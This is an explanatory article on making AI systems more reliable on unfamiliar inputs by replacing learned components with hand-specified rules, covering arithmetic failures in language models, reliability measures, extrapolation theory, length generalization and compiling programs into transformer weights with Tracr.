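# Replacing learned components with hand-specified mechanisms to make AI systems more reliable on unfamiliar inputs

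## What is replaced, and how to tell whether it helped

Many AI systems learn from examples to do things that people already know how to do by rule, such as adding integers. The method taught in school, adding column by column and carrying, works for numbers of any length. A neural network trained on worked sums gives right answers for numbers of the lengths it saw in training, but often fails on longer ones. One remedy is to have the written rule do the addition instead of the trained part of the system. Researchers have tried this with arithmetic and with the equations of physics, aiming to make systems more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Judging whether the whole system improves is harder than it looks, because even a rule that never errs helps only if the rest of the system gives it the right problems in the right form.

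Large language models show the same weakness. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, to add two random numbers of equal length, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without running code became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. In most of the errors these three models made, the model either misaligned the numbers by a few places or misjudged a carry in a borderline column, one that summed to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds of error account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. The carry errors seem to occur independently. If a model misjudges each borderline column with probability ε, it adds n such columns without a carry error with probability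 (1 − ε)ⁿ. About 19% of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so an error rate of just 1% per borderline column makes roughly one 100-digit sum in six wrong.

Learned addition doesn't have to break down this way. In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri (2026) added a small recurrent part to a network, a state of four numbers that the network updates digit by digit. After training on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, the network got every test sum right up to 1,000 digits, while a standard transformer trained the same way fell to 0% outside the training range. The recurrent part suits addition because each carry depends only on the current column and the previous carry. Choosing that design required knowing this about addition, but the network learned the rule itself from training. Other attempts have had less consistent results. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), training on longer related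 tasks extended the range of addition by amounts that varied with the random seed, and the models in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) still lost accuracy beyond the one to eight digits of their training. A hand-written rule should therefore be compared with a better-designed learned part as well as with the one it would replace.

### The parts and their names

A *learned component* is a part of a system that learned its behaviour from data. A *specified mechanism* is a part that follows a rule someone wrote explicitly, as code, an equation or hand-set weights. Its *scope* is the set of inputs on which it is meant to be correct. The scope of column addition, for example, is every pair of whole numbers in ordinary notation. *Coverage* is the share of inputs met in use that fall within the scope. The coverage of column addition may be tiny in a customer-service assistant, which gets few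 sums. Coverage can also change from month to month as users send different inputs, even if the code stays the same.

The *router* determines, for each input, whether the mechanism or the learned component answers. It can be a line of code that looks for digits and a plus sign, a second trained network, or the language model when it chooses whether to call a calculator. The *interface* is the point where a learned component passes values to the mechanism or takes them back. If a user asks how many eggs there are in fourteen boxes of three dozen, the model has to turn the question into 14 × 36 before the mechanism can compute the answer. In the test by Bie and colleagues, the one model that could run code did far better than the others on long sums. Its remaining errors were either in routing, when it failed to call the tool, or at the interface, when it copied the tool's answer wrongly.

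In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) distinguishes reading a number correctly, so that 0.5, ½ and 50% are recognized as the same quantity, from carrying out a procedure on it. A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 has failed at reading. A hand-specified adder replaces only the procedure, so the learned component still has to read the numbers.

The symbols exchanged across the interface must also have the same meaning on both sides. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where they don't. A network receives three images of digits, and its only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy that rule perfectly by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, without learning to recognise digits. This is one form of *specification error*, a mismatch between the rule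 someone wrote and what the task requires.

### Ways for an input to be unfamiliar

*Out of distribution* means unlike the training data, and the phrase is useful only with a statement of how the inputs differ. They can be longer, with more digits or more deeply nested brackets. They can contain larger values, such as temperatures in a record-breaking heatwave. They can also combine familiar pieces in new ways or mention a new entity, such as a chemical compound absent from the training set.

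Small format changes can do as much damage as any of these. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written like 49+07=056, and it got 92% of them right. Shintani then added one more leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056, and accuracy fell to 0.08%, though the numbers were no larger and the sums required no new digit rules. Accuracy was 0.02% on true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds column. Including the padded sums in training raised accuracy on them to 44%, but accuracy on the original format fell to 59%.

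A held-out score means little unless one knows how the tester chose what to hold out. In the same experiment, a simple baseline that only reassembles digit rules from the remaining sums scored 100% on a randomly held-out fifth of the two-digit sums, because every rule still appeared somewhere in the rest. When Shintani held back particular pairs of ones digits instead, the baseline scored zero.

Written rules also have limits of this kind. The programming language Python converts the text "049" into the number 49, but rejects 049 as an error when it is written directly as a number in code. Whether a written rule accepts leading zeros therefore depends on which of these methods the engineer chose.

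### Accuracy, reliability and predictability

*Accuracy* is the share of inputs that a system gets right. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability, and that a claim of *reliability* needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong even though each part can look sound in isolation.

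*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability, including how consistently a system performs the same task. Its consistency score is (2s − 1)², where s is the success rate over five runs of a task. The score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on open-ended assistant tasks. The paper suggests that the more structured setting of customer service may make consistent behaviour easier, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

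Rabanser and colleagues count predictability as part of reliability, but this section treats it separately because it is much of the expected benefit of a written rule. *Predictability* is how well someone can tell in advance whether the system will succeed on a given input. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, compare two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better overall but fails at random. The first is safer because the driver knows when to take over. To measure predictability, they pair a model with a predictor of its successes and find the largest share of inputs they can accept while keeping errors under a chosen limit, such as 5%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) credits Zhou and colleagues with the term "predictable AI". Zhou and colleagues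 argue that in high-stakes uses, predictability is a better goal than unpredictable gains in average performance.

When a specified mechanism has a checkable scope, predicting when it will be right takes little extra work. An adder, for example, will be right if its input is two whole numbers and a plus sign. This assurance covers only the adder, and when a language model does the routing and copying, its errors in those steps are as hard to predict as its other mistakes.

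The strongest current models can answer a question correctly and still be unreliable when it is repeated or slightly changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When credit required consistent success across repeated runs and variants, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. These are not everyday error rates, because a family's starting question was used only if at least one of five models got it wrong during selection. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which limits what hand-specified rules could fix, because nobody knows how to write a procedure for counting how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them.

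### A transformer in brief

Most language models, and many of the networks in the replacement experiments, are *transformers*. A transformer processes text as *tokens*, the pieces that software splits it into. How the text is split affects arithmetic. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and a token's place value depends on how long the number is. Bie and colleagues found GPT-5 more accurate on numbers whose digit count is a multiple of three.

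Each token becomes a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds to them:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum at each position is the *residual stream*. Any layer can read what earlier layers have added to it. The *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what each layer computes. Training normally sets them, but a person can also set some by hand.

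*Attention heads* move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. At each position, it scores the query q against the key k of that position and every earlier one as q·k/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key. It then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The *feed-forward layer* (also called an MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

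*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, adds two numbers. GPT-J represents a number as a point on a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A few attention heads copy the two numbers to the final position; 20 of the model's 448 heads account for about 84% of the heads' combined effect. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then combine the two spirals into the spiral for the sum, much as one adds angles on a clock face, and later layers turn it into an answer. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Other researchers interpret this kind of arithmetic as a collection of heuristics with no single algorithm behind it. On either account, the model doesn't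 add column by column and carry, so nobody can simply replace a faulty adder inside it with a correct one.

A standard measure of how well a model predicts text is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Researchers use perplexity to see whether a change has damaged a model's general ability, but it is a poor test of whether the change fixed arithmetic. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, raising the probability of each of those answers from 0.1 to 1 lowers perplexity by only about 0.02%.

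### Inside, beside or after

A specified mechanism can sit inside the network, between or within its layers. An engineer may add hand-set weights to a trained model, or compute all the weights from a program, which gives a *compiled transformer*. The mechanism passes its result to later layers through the residual stream, so it doesn't need to exchange text with the model. The danger is a *bypass*, in which the old learned route may remain and produce answers without using the new part. Evaluating a replacement inside a network also requires distinguishing correctness from *faithfulness*, which is how closely the replacement matches the original component's behavior. For example, a perfectly faithful copy of GPT-J's adder would get a fifth of those sums wrong.

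The mechanism can also be a tool outside the network, which the model calls with explicit inputs. The calls leave a record, so an engineer can count how often the model failed to call the tool when it should have.

A hand-specified mechanism can also come after the learned model, as a checker that accepts, repairs or rejects a finished output. Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging a model to follow a rule from enforcing the rule. Penalties during training encourage compliance but guarantee nothing about future inputs, whereas a check at the time of use can enforce the rule, as far as the written specification covers it. How much this helps depends on the errors the check has to catch. Casting out nines, for example, checks a sum by comparing remainders after division by 9. It catches a single wrong carry, which changes the sum by a power of ten and so always changes the remainder.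 But shifting one number by a few places multiplies it by a power of ten, which doesn't change its remainder, so the check would always miss a sum whose only error is misalignment. Misalignment was one of the two most common errors in the tests by Bie and colleagues.

Systems that join a neural network to explicit rules, logic or programs go by the name *neurosymbolic*, wherever the rules sit.

### The accounting

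For a mechanism that answers some inputs in place of the learned component, a short formula shows whether the change pays. It needs seven quantities:

- p, the coverage
- r, the share of in-scope inputs that the router sends to the mechanism
- t, the share of those that cross the interface correctly, both ways
- m, the mechanism's accuracy on what it correctly receives
- a and b, the learned component's accuracy inside and outside the scope
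- f, the share of out-of-scope inputs that the router sends to the mechanism by mistake, all of which count as wrong answers

Without the mechanism, accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b. With it, accuracy is

p[rtm + (1 − r)a] + (1 − p)(1 − f)b

Subtracting one from the other gives the break-even rule. The change pays when

p·r(tm − a) > (1 − p)f·b

The left side is the system's gain on problems the rule can handle, and the right side is its loss on problems the rule should not have received.

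Suppose 30% of inputs are in scope and the mechanism is perfect (m = 1). The router catches 95% of the in-scope inputs, and 98% of those cross the interface intact. It also wrongly sends 1% of out-of-scope inputs to the mechanism. The learned component gets 60% of in-scope inputs and 90% of out-of-scope inputs right. The gain is 0.3 × 0.95 × (0.98 − 0.6), or about 0.108, and the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.006. The table adds two cases in which the inputs shift.

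| Case | Learned component alone | With the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs (a = 0.6, r = 0.95) | 0.81 | 0.912 |
| A shift cuts a to 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.905 |
| The same shift also cuts r to 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.786 |

In the second row, the mechanism works as hoped. The learned component's performance collapses on in-scope problems, but the system's performance barely changes. The third row is more worrying because a router that is itself a trained network receives the same unfamiliar inputs as the learned component and may fail on them too. Such failures remove nearly half of the gain, even though the mechanism still works perfectly. A router that uses an explicit rule avoids this problem, provided the inputs arrive in a form the rule can test.

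Even a perfect mechanism doesn't help if tm is no higher than a, because the left side of the break-even rule is then zero or negative. Llama 3.1 8B already gets 98.0% of two-digit sums right, so a flawless adder behind an interface that garbles 2% of them would gain nothing, and any misrouting would lower overall accuracy. Coverage, the share of inputs in scope, matters just as much. With the first row's figures, the router could misdirect up to 17% of out-of-scope inputs before the benefit vanished. If only 1% of inputs were in scope, misdirecting 0.4% of the others would be enough to cancel it.

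The formula makes two assumptions worth checking in any real case. The term (1 − r)a assumes that the in-scope inputs the router misses are no harder than average. They may well be harder, but even if the learned component got every one of them wrong, accuracy would fall by less than one point in the first row and by only 1.5 points in the third. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, and the conclusion can reverse if they are not. With the first row's figures, the gain disappears if a misdirected question does about 17 times as much harm as a wrong sum, which is easy to imagine when the sums are restaurant bills and the misdirected questions are about drug doses.

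## What theory says about extrapolation

Whether a hand-specified mechanism is worth adding depends largely on how badly the learned component performs on unfamiliar inputs. In a few simple cases, we can predict the component's performance mathematically before any testing. The simplest case is a small network that learns a curve from examples.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks alternate affine layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add constants, with *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which turn negative values into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. In a network with one input x and one hidden layer, each unit contributes a term a·max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a breakpoint and slopes steadily on the other. The sum of these terms is a chain of straight segments. Training fits these segments to the examples, but no term changes slope past the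 last breakpoint, so the output continues at the same slope forever.

Suppose such a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 4, and its segments join points on the curve that are 0.5 apart. Between neighbouring breakpoints a and b, the segment lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x), which is largest halfway between them. If h is the spacing and f″ is the curve's second derivative (2 for x²), the largest error is

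h² · max|f″| / 8 = 0.5² × 2 / 8 = 0.0625

That would be hard to see on a graph. But the last segment, from 3.5 to 4, has a slope of 7.5, so the network predicts 46 at x = 8, where the true value is 64. Even a network that continued past x = 4 at the curve's exact slope there, which is 8, would predict only 48.

More examples from the same range hardly help. At a distance d beyond the edge of the data, the error is d² + hd, where h is the spacing between breakpoints. Closer breakpoints shrink the second term but not the first. The error grows gradually, and at x = 4.1 it is 0.06, slightly less than the worst error within the data's range.

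Real networks fit less closely. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a ten-unit network on x² over this range and measured errors of up to 0.27 inside it. They also trained networks with other kinds of unit on x² from −3 to 3. One used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, and returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Another used sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, and its output also levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

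The architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a network becomes linear soon after its training data end, since some breakpoints could lie much further out. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that training produces this behaviour in an idealized case. For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained in infinitesimally small steps, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/distance. Ordinary networks behaved similarly in the paper's experiments, where straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

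The same property makes these networks good at extrapolating linear targets, because continuing in a straight line is then correct. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized network converges to the right linear function everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input never varied in training, or when some inputs always had the same sign. For example, a network trained only on houses of one size can't learn how size affects the heating bill.

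### Building in the part that bends

If a network extrapolates only straight lines well, an engineer can write the nonlinear step by hand and leave the network a linear one to learn. Xu and colleagues tested this on shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds them by repeating one update at every point u of a road map:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

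A *graph neural network*, which passes values between connected points, has the same repeating structure. The usual version adds up the values from neighbouring points, so its learned parts have to approximate the minimum, which isn't linear. With the minimum built in, they only have to learn addition. This greatly improved performance on unfamiliar graphs and made less difference on familiar ones. Errors still rose when the training graphs had too few or too many connections.

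The researchers got a similar improvement in predicting how bodies move under gravity by computing the inverse-square term from its formula and supplying the result as an input. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it made the remaining task nearly linear.

In both cases a person supplied the hard part of the answer. Anyone who knows Bellman–Ford can run it directly, so the method is most useful when people know only part of the procedure.

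### Errors that add up

Small error rates matter more in long calculations, as the carry errors in long sums showed. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that probability to 99%, its error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 steps. These figures assume that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. If errors cluster in a few hard problems, more of the other calculations finish without one, and a system that checks its own work can correct some of its errors.

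When the steps pass along numbers that can be slightly wrong, Rocha and colleagues give a bound on the final error:

final error ≤ Σₖ εₖ · Lₖ₊₁ · Lₖ₊₂ ⋯ Lₙ

Here εₖ is the largest error that step k adds, and each L is the largest factor by which a later step can multiply an error it receives. If 20 steps each add an error of at most 0.0001 and pass on the errors they receive unchanged (L = 1), the total error is at most 0.002. If each step can double the errors it receives (L = 2), the bound is about 105. If each step halves them (L = 1/2), the total stays below 0.0002 for any number of steps.

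A specified mechanism that computes its step exactly has ε = 0, but its L still affects the bound. For example, if the input to an exact squaring step is 10.1 when it should be 10, the output is 102.01 instead of 100. Replacing a learned step with an exact mechanism therefore removes the errors that step made, but not the errors it receives from earlier steps. The bound also requires each ε to hold for every possible input, so an error measured on familiar data doesn't meet this requirement once the chain produces values unlike those data.

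### Rules about new names

Some networks also can't apply rules about relations to people or objects absent from their training data. For example, if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. A program can apply this rule to any names. Some networks instead learn a vector for each entity and each relation, so that adding the "parent" vector to Alice's vector gives one close to Bob's. After training on Alice, Bob and Charlie, such a network may correctly infer that Alice is Charlie's grandparent. It can't do the same for David, Eve and Frank if they were absent from training, because it has no trained vectors for them. Rocha and colleagues see this as the same problem as networks extrapolating in a straight line beyond their data, where the network also fits the examples without learning the rule.

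They acknowledge that the limit comes from giving each entity its own vector and doesn't apply to all neural networks. They describe two designs that avoid it and can handle new entities. ESBN stores the appearance of each item in a memory separate from the part that learns the rule. GraIL describes an entity only by its position among its neighbours in a graph. A language model doesn't need a separate vector for each person either, since it represents an unfamiliar name with familiar tokens and their context. The argument therefore doesn't show that a language model must fail on David, Eve and Frank, but how reliably it succeeds has to be tested.

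### What a transformer can express and what training finds

Much of the theory about transformers concerns longer inputs. The two main questions are whether a single set of weights solves the task at every length and, if so, whether training on short examples finds those weights. The answers can differ, as they do for *parity*, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers can express a procedure for parity, but they have great difficulty learning one.

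Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One set of weights can perform the task at every length.
- The procedure is a short program in RASP-L, a restricted language in which each line fits into at most one transformer layer.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

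Their experiments fitted this pattern. Transformers generalized on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying strings without repeats, but failed on ordinary addition, parity and copying strings with repeats.

Zhou and colleagues then labelled each digit's position and put the last digit of the answer first, so that the model could work out each carry from the digits just before it. Most models trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column. With the labels but the usual digit order, the models failed on these long carries until training included carries of many lengths. The models still learned to add from examples, but people who understood carrying had chosen a format that made this easy.

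In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture. They used C-RASP, a related language whose programs work mainly by counting the earlier positions that meet some condition. If a task has a C-RASP program, an idealized training procedure eventually generalizes to inputs twice as long as those it has seen. The procedure chooses a transformer that fits every shorter example perfectly and is close to the simplest one that does, by a particular measure of simplicity. The guarantee doesn't cover adding numbers of any length in the usual format or copying arbitrary strings.

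They also trained ordinary transformers to recognize 17 kinds of string, using examples of up to 50 symbols and testing on 101 to 150. The models generalized on the 13 kinds that had C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. A programmer could solve one of those four with a single line of code. The task is to decide whether, in a string of a's, b's and e's, the last symbol other than e is a b.

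Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, studied how long training examples must be to guarantee perfect generalization to longer inputs. They proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the C-RASP program alone, even for two-layer transformers. With fixed numerical precision, as on real computers, a bound exists but can grow exponentially with program size. Particular tasks can be much easier, and *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives computable bounds for a restricted class of two-layer programs. None of these results describes gradient-based training, the method developers use, and *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves bounds for it to future work.

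*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It compared the predictions of seven theories with how small transformers performed on inputs of length up to 256 after training on lengths 8 to 32. C-RASP predicted 13 of 16 outcomes correctly, and the next best theory predicted 10. Two of C-RASP's three misses involved matching brackets up to a fixed nesting depth. C-RASP programs exist for these tasks, but none of the trained models generalized well enough to count as a success. The third miss was a lookup task that C-RASP predicted would be hard, but small transformers learned it.

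Across the seven theories, predictions of failure were much more accurate than predictions of success. Altabaa and colleagues explain that a hand-built solution proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Their models couldn't fit even the training data on parity. Setting the weights by hand would avoid this training problem.

Changing the architecture can also help, as with the recurrent part that Mohri added for addition. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) got better results on longer inputs by running the same layers more times on harder problems. Letting a transformer write out intermediate steps helps too. With hand-set weights and enough steps, it can carry out any computation. But *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) reports a proof by Kraus and colleagues that, under standard assumptions, what it can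 learn and extend to longer inputs is far more limited and stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve.

### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues propose a criterion that covers both curves and relations. In their view, a system generalizes beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Matching that process on the training examples isn't enough. They call this requirement *exactness at inference* because the computation must be exact when the system answers, regardless of how the system found the rule. A formula discovered by a neural network can therefore pass. An exact calculation of a probability also passes, but rounding a trained network's output to yes or no doesn't make the network exact.

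For systems with several parts, they add a *propagation rule*, which says that an output is subject to the limits of every fitted part on the path that computes it, but not to those of fitted parts elsewhere. They tested this on a quantity that depends only on distance from a central point, as 1/r². One group of networks received r from an exact formula and learned only how the quantity varies with it. The formula protected these networks against changes of angle but not of distance. Their error at unfamiliar angles was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar data, while at unfamiliar distances it was 4.88, twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

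The rule sorts hybrid systems by what runs when they answer, which can differ from what one would guess from their descriptions.

| System | What runs when it answers | Verdict of Rocha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | Trained networks score statements, and fuzzy logic combines the scores | Fails |
| Differentiable inductive logic programming | A symbolic program found during training, without the network | Passes |
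| Tensor Logic at temperature zero | Logical rules, as operations on arrays of true and false values | Passes for entities already in the arrays |
| DeepProbLog | Exact probabilistic logic, using probabilities from trained networks | The logic is exact, but answers inherit the networks' limits |

Logic Tensor Networks contain a full logical language but still fail to extrapolate, because a trained network evaluates every statement. Differentiable inductive logic programming also uses a network, but only to search for a program. In one experiment that Rocha and colleagues cite, a program learned from the integers 0 to 6 worked on integers of any size.

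### Where the argument is weaker

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion is not a theorem. They would consider it refuted if a fitted model exactly matched a process that is not piecewise linear, even on inputs chosen to make the model fail. Such a refutation is hard to establish, because a defender of the criterion could say that any successful model must have acquired the right structure. For example, one can say that Mohri's network learned the exact rule for addition, but this would have been hard to know before the test.

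Many uses also don't require exactness. The straight-line network was as accurate at x = 4.1 as it was within the range of its training data, so an engineer who never needs to go beyond 4.1 has little reason to replace it.

The results about straight lines also don't carry over directly to every network, because they concern networks whose output can grow without limit. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found that networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant answer as the inputs become less familiar. Transformers also rescale the values passing between their layers to keep them within bounds. A language model can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but we can't predict how from the x² example.

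The most serious difficulty is that the argument for a written rule assumes someone knows the right one. Suppose an engineer predicts how far a skydiver has fallen with the rule ½gt², which ignores air resistance. If the skydiver's speed levels off at 55 metres per second, the standard drag equation gives a fall of 244 metres after 8 seconds. The engineer's rule gives 314 metres, and exact arithmetic doesn't correct the error because the rule itself has the wrong structure. A straight line that continues from the true position and speed at 4 seconds gives 207 metres, which is closer.

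Searching for the rule automatically has the same weakness. Rocha and colleagues gave a search program data from the function sin(x² + y²), and it recovered the formula almost perfectly. When they removed sine from the operations it could use, the program returned a wrong formula without any warning. The error was detectable because the formula fit the training data poorly, but noisy measurements could make a poor fit harder to spot.

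### Guarantees for one particular network

A different approach is to prove something about a single trained network. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all, and they found an average accuracy of 99.92%. But each additional number multiplies the possible inputs by 64, so checking every input soon becomes impractical.

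The researchers therefore studied how the networks worked. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the number with the most attention. Knowing this let them write shorter proofs that cover many inputs at once. Wherever their explanation was incomplete, they assumed the unexplained part made the network perform as badly as possible.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate operations |
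|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the network into three pathways | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Better understanding made shorter proofs possible, but the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The main obstacle was that the researchers couldn't rule out that small unexplained errors magnified one another from step to step. In some proofs, allowing for this worst case left a guarantee close to zero.

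These networks have one layer and no feed-forward part, and the proofs cover only lists of four numbers in the training range. A programmer can write a function that finds the largest number in a list of any length and prove it correct in a few lines. Where such a function can replace a learned component, its correctness is far easier to guarantee.

### From theorems to deployed systems

Language models in use differ from the networks in these theorems in how they are trained and how they answer. Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained models tasks with up to 128 items and turned off intermediate reasoning. C-RASP predicted 12 of 17 outcomes. At the largest size, none of the five models could reliably tell which of two symbols was more common, although small transformers learned to do so. But at least one could tell whether a graph contained a particular connection, which the small transformers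 failed to learn. A theory of the architecture alone can't account for such differences, because they also depend on training. None of the seven theories covers models that reason in steps.

The propagation rule is easier to apply because it requires only a diagram of which parts feed into which. If a language model reads a prescription and passes the numbers to a calculator, the final dose is only as reliable as the model's reading, even if the multiplication is exact. The diagram can't show how often the model passes on a wrong number, which has to be measured with tests on real prescriptions.

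## Compiling a program into transformer weights

A programmer can write out the steps of a task and have software compute transformer weights that carry them out, without training. This is attractive for tasks like parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. The small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on parity couldn't fit even their training data, but a transformer whose matrices contain just 17 non-zero numbers can solve it for four-bit strings.

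### A language shaped like a transformer

A program compiled into transformer weights can use only operations that a transformer can perform. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a language limited to these operations. RASP-L and C-RASP, the languages in the theorems about longer inputs, are later variants of RASP.

Every variable in RASP is a sequence as long as the input. For the input "hey", the variable *tokens* is [h, e, y] and *indices*, which gives the positions, is [0, 1, 2]. Programs combine three basic operations:

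- *Elementwise* operations change each position on its own, so indices + 1 is [1, 2, 3]. In a transformer, a feed-forward layer does this.
- *Select* compares every position with every other and records in a grid which pairs meet a condition. The grid corresponds to the pattern of an attention head.
- *Aggregate* takes a grid and a sequence and, at each position, averages the values that its row of the grid selects. This is the weighted sum that an attention head computes.

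Two lines reverse a word:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey", *flip* is this grid:

```
0 0 1
0 1 0
1 0 0
```

The top row selects the last letter and the bottom row selects the first, so the result is "yeh". When a row selects several numbers, such as 10 and 20, the result is their average, 15.

A RASP program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. A select condition can depend on only two positions, because attention compares positions in pairs. With these restrictions, the program shows how many layers and heads are enough for the task.

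### From operations to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It first works out every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. It then gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so one result can't overwrite another. A numerical variable gets a single direction and is stored as a distance along it. A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others.

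Tracr then turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward layer and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head. It arranges them so that every result is computed before a later layer uses it.

### Parity on four bits

This program computes the parity of a four-bit string from the share of its bits that are 1:

```
is_one = (tokens == "1")
all    = select(1, 1, ==)
share  = aggregate(all, is_one)
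parity = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0   when share = 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1
```

Take the input 1011, which has three 1s, so the answer should be 1. Tracr puts a start marker in front of the input, which gives a head somewhere to look when it selects nothing else. The table shows the residual stream at the end of the calculation. The first four columns come from the input, and the last three start at zero. (Tracr would also add directions for the positions, which parity doesn't need.)

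| Position | tok 0 | tok 1 | start | one | is_one | share | parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

**Filling in is_one.** Tracr's networks begin with an attention layer, which has nothing to do here. The first feed-forward layer multiplies each row x by W₁, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by W₂:

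```
W1 = [0 1 0 0 0 0 0] (as a column)
W2 = [0 0 0 0 1 0 0]
```

W₁ reads the "tok 1" column and W₂ writes the result to "is_one".

**Filling in share.** The next attention layer has one head. Its query weights, key weights and scaling combine into a seven-by-seven matrix M, and the score between positions i and j is xᵢMxⱼᵀ. Only one row of M contains anything but zeros:

```
       tok 0  tok 1  start  one  is_one  share  parity
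one     100    100    50     0     0       0      0
```

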